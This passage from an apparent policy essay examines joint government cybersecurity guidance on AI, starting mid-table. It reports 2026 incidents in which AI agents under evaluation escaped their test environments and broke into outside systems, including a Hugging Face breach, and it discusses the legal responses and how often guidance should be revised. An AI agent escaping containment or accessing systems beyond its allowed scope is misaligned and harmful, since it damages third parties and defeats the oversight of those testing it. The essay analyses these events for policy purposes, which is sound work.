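| Weakness | Powerful members delay or depart | Laws improve more than results | Some states break the norms they affirm | Nobody checks |

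The FATF's experience is the most encouraging for a drafter, as its recommendations acquired force without becoming a treaty.

### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents under evaluation at several leading companies escaped their test environments and broke into outside systems. OpenAI disclosed the best-known case, a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face, on 21 July. Anthropic, Google and Meta also reported incidents, and Johnson writes that many researchers at the leading developers think hundreds or thousands of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer. By then, CISA and its partners had been promoting secure-by-design software for more than three years. The Five Eyes guidance on AI agents had come out 81 days before OpenAI's announcement.

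Fifteen state attorneys general responded with existing laws, writing to OpenAI that it might have broken consumer protection and data privacy law. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* lists their demands that the company preserve its records, protect employees who reported wrongdoing, and stop the tests until it could show that they were safe. In the passages of the letter quoted in City & State PA (2026), the attorneys general accuse OpenAI of "unprecedented and alarming misconduct" and do not mention any joint guidance.

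California went further and sued OpenAI on 16 November. Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls the company a public nuisance under state law and its safety promises deceptive. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as only one of "80 known incidents", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. It said it had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since July.

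California also had leverage that no joint document provides. When Bonta cleared OpenAI's corporate restructuring in 2025, he signed a binding agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model. The agreement shows how a government can get enforceable promises from a developer that needs its approval for something else. *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), the Shopifreaks newsletter's summary of reporting by Politico, does not suggest that the agreement drew on the agencies' guidance.

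The federal government mostly offered more voluntary advice. Within weeks of the breaches, the White House had completed a framework for voluntary tests of advanced models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). In October, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the administration to make safety standards and independent testing mandatory (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*).

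Two days after that report, NIST, the NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), whose ten practices address some of the gaps in the joint documents. It advises developers to notify the government of incidents, share information publicly and set up a channel through which affected outsiders can report problems. It also defines a "near-miss" as an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not. Aviation regulators have long collected reports of near-misses because they are far more common than crashes and reveal many of the same faults. All ten practices are voluntary, so AI developers can still keep their near-misses private.

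The NSA's language became a little stronger over the year, which is one of the few ways an agency without enforcement powers can put more pressure on organisations. In May, the NSA wrote that organisations "are encouraged" to adopt the advice on AI agents. In October, NSA (2026) used the words "strongly encourage" about adopting the ten practices.

### Whether anyone invoked the joint texts

The news reports on California's suit mention no joint document. The complaint itself may cite one, but the claims the reports describe, public nuisance and deception, come from state law. The US agencies name NIST's own frameworks as foundations of their ten practices.

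The clearest reference to a joint text comes from Australia. On 12 November its cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) published advice on containing AI agents during tests. *Securing AI testing environments* says that it complements the May guidance on agents. This is continuity more than adoption, since the centre co-wrote the May guidance. The new publication calls the earlier one "ASD's" and doesn't name the other five agencies.

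The silence could have an innocent explanation, because the 2023 Guidelines mainly tell providers how to protect their systems from attackers, whereas in these incidents the AI agents were the ones breaking in. The October practices make this difference explicit by excluding cases in which an attacker manipulated the agent. The May guidance comes much closer to covering such incidents, because it advises limiting agents' access and planning for unexpected behaviour. But it is written mainly for organisations that adopt agents, and Australia evidently thought that testing needed a separate document.

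A prosecutor with a statute also has little need for advice, but the May guidance would have helped California on one point. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta argues the attack was "entirely foreseeable". The six agencies behind the guidance had warned less than three months earlier that agents might pursue their goals in harmful ways, which is evidence that the risk was known.

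The reaction to the incidents is evidence of a norm by the fourth test, because governments treated the breaches as a fault and OpenAI gave explanations instead of denying that it owed any. But that norm, that a company should not break into other people's computers, is decades older than the joint AI documents. The United States made such conduct a federal crime in the 1980s. If the new guidance had also become a norm, critics would have objected that OpenAI gave its agents more access than the agencies advised, but nobody prominent seems to have done so.

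### How quickly the advice goes out of date

On 22 June 2026, a month before OpenAI's announcement, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies warned that assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months, not years". They also said that secure-by-design must become standard practice and "not an aspiration", which implies that it was not yet standard. Reuters found the three-page statement light on detail and mostly a repetition of core advice.

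The agency heads gave no evidence for "months", but an omission in their own statement soon provided some. The statement describes AI as a tool that helps malicious people attack and defenders respond. It does not mention the danger of an AI system breaking into a network without instructions, which OpenAI made public 29 days later.

Most joint texts take longer than a few months to write, and some take years to revise.

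| Text | Measured from | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure-by-design guide, second edition | First edition, April 2023 | October 2023 | 6 months |
| SBOM for AI | Concept paper endorsed, May 2025 | May 2026 | 12 months |
| Minimum elements for ordinary SBOMs | First version, July 2021 | July 2026 | 5 years |
| 2023 Guidelines, second edition | First edition, November 2023 | None apparent by December 2026 | Over 3 years |
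| US practices on agent incidents | OpenAI's disclosure, 21 July 2026 | 16 October 2026 | 87 days |

The fastest document in the table is the only one without foreign signatories, but an agency working alone can also be slow. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents on 14 May 2026 with more than 400 participants, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the report on 2 November, 172 days later. The most publicised incidents of the year happened in between. NIST had yet to update its guidelines on incident response, which was one of the main follow-up tasks.

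The NCSC and CISA promised in 2023 to review the Guidelines regularly. They may have done so and decided no change was needed, but they have not told readers. A developer reading the text today cannot tell whether the agencies still endorse all of it or have not reviewed it recently.

The US agencies now write about "super intelligence", which Johnson calls the government's preferred term, while Australia's November advice still refers to AI. Agencies would have to agree on what to call the subject before they could write a new joint text.

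### The case for frequent revision

Outdated advice can do harm if readers trust it. A company that followed the 2023 Guidelines carefully might have focused on keeping intruders out of its models and given little thought to what the models could access. Regular revision also gives new signatories a chance to influence the text, as the second edition of the secure-by-design guide did in a small way.

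The speed of drafting matters as much as the interval between editions. Suppose that the evidence behind a text dates from the start of drafting, that drafting takes w months, and that a new edition appears every r months. The average age of the evidence that readers are using is then

w + r/2.

If drafting takes a year and a new edition appears every two years, the average is 24 months (12 for drafting plus half the two-year interval). Publishing every six months would reduce it to 15 months (12 + 3), but the agencies would always have two drafts in progress. Cutting the drafting time to three months and keeping the two-year interval would also give 15 months (3 + 12). A small agency would probably find one short burst of work every two years easier to manage than permanent negotiation.

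If assumptions expire within months, neither schedule is good enough. Even the 87 days that three American agencies needed would be hard for 18 governments to match.

### The case for a stable text

The precautions in these documents stay useful longer than the assumptions about who will attack and how. The Five Eyes agency heads admitted that their recommended actions "are not new". Their advice to limit access follows the principle of least privilege, which the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described in 1975. The same principle is the first technical control in the American practices of October 2026. A company that had applied it strictly to its test environments would have been better protected last summer, whatever it believed about AI agents.

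Stability also helps a text spread. Standards bodies, lawyers and procurement officers need a text that will not change while they work on it. DSIT and ETSI took two years to turn the 2023 Guidelines into a European Standard, and if a new edition had appeared every six months, they would have had to deal with four. Frequent new editions would also make it harder for providers and customers to settle on one format, because each might be using a different version.

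Revising an agreement also gives opponents another chance to weaken it. Banks could argue for lighter rules in every new round of the Basel accords, and the later parts of Basel III were long delayed. If the agencies reopened the 2023 Guidelines, companies that helped write them might ask the agencies to soften the demand for free audit logs.

### Changing one part at a time

The UN and the FATF have both updated their texts while keeping them stable. At the UN, experts from 25 countries added explanations to each of the eleven cyber norms in 2021 without changing the norms. The FATF has completely revised its recommendations only a few times since 1990. In between, it amends individual recommendations and publishes guidance on new subjects such as virtual currencies.

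The AI agencies could do the same by moving specific threats and test methods into a dated annex, which a smaller group would revise every six months. The signatories could agree in advance that a change takes effect after 30 days unless one of them objects, which would avoid another round of clearance in 18 capitals. Some governments would dislike having their silence count as consent, so the annex should contain nothing that affects their laws.

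National agencies already provide part of this informally. On the day of the June statement, New Zealand's NCSC pointed readers to its own, more specific advice on the most advanced models, and said it was using such models itself and talking to their developers to keep that advice current. This is quicker than a joint revision, but a company operating in five countries may have to compare five sets of updates, which is the problem joint guidance was supposed to solve.

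An expiry date would be easy to add to either kind of text. In the May guidance on agents, the six agencies tell organisations to expect unexpected behaviour "until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature". The technology company TinyFish picked out this passage as the guidance's main instruction. Nobody is responsible for deciding when that has happened. If the guidance lapsed after 18 months unless the agencies renewed it, they would have to reread it by November 2027, and readers would know whether they had.
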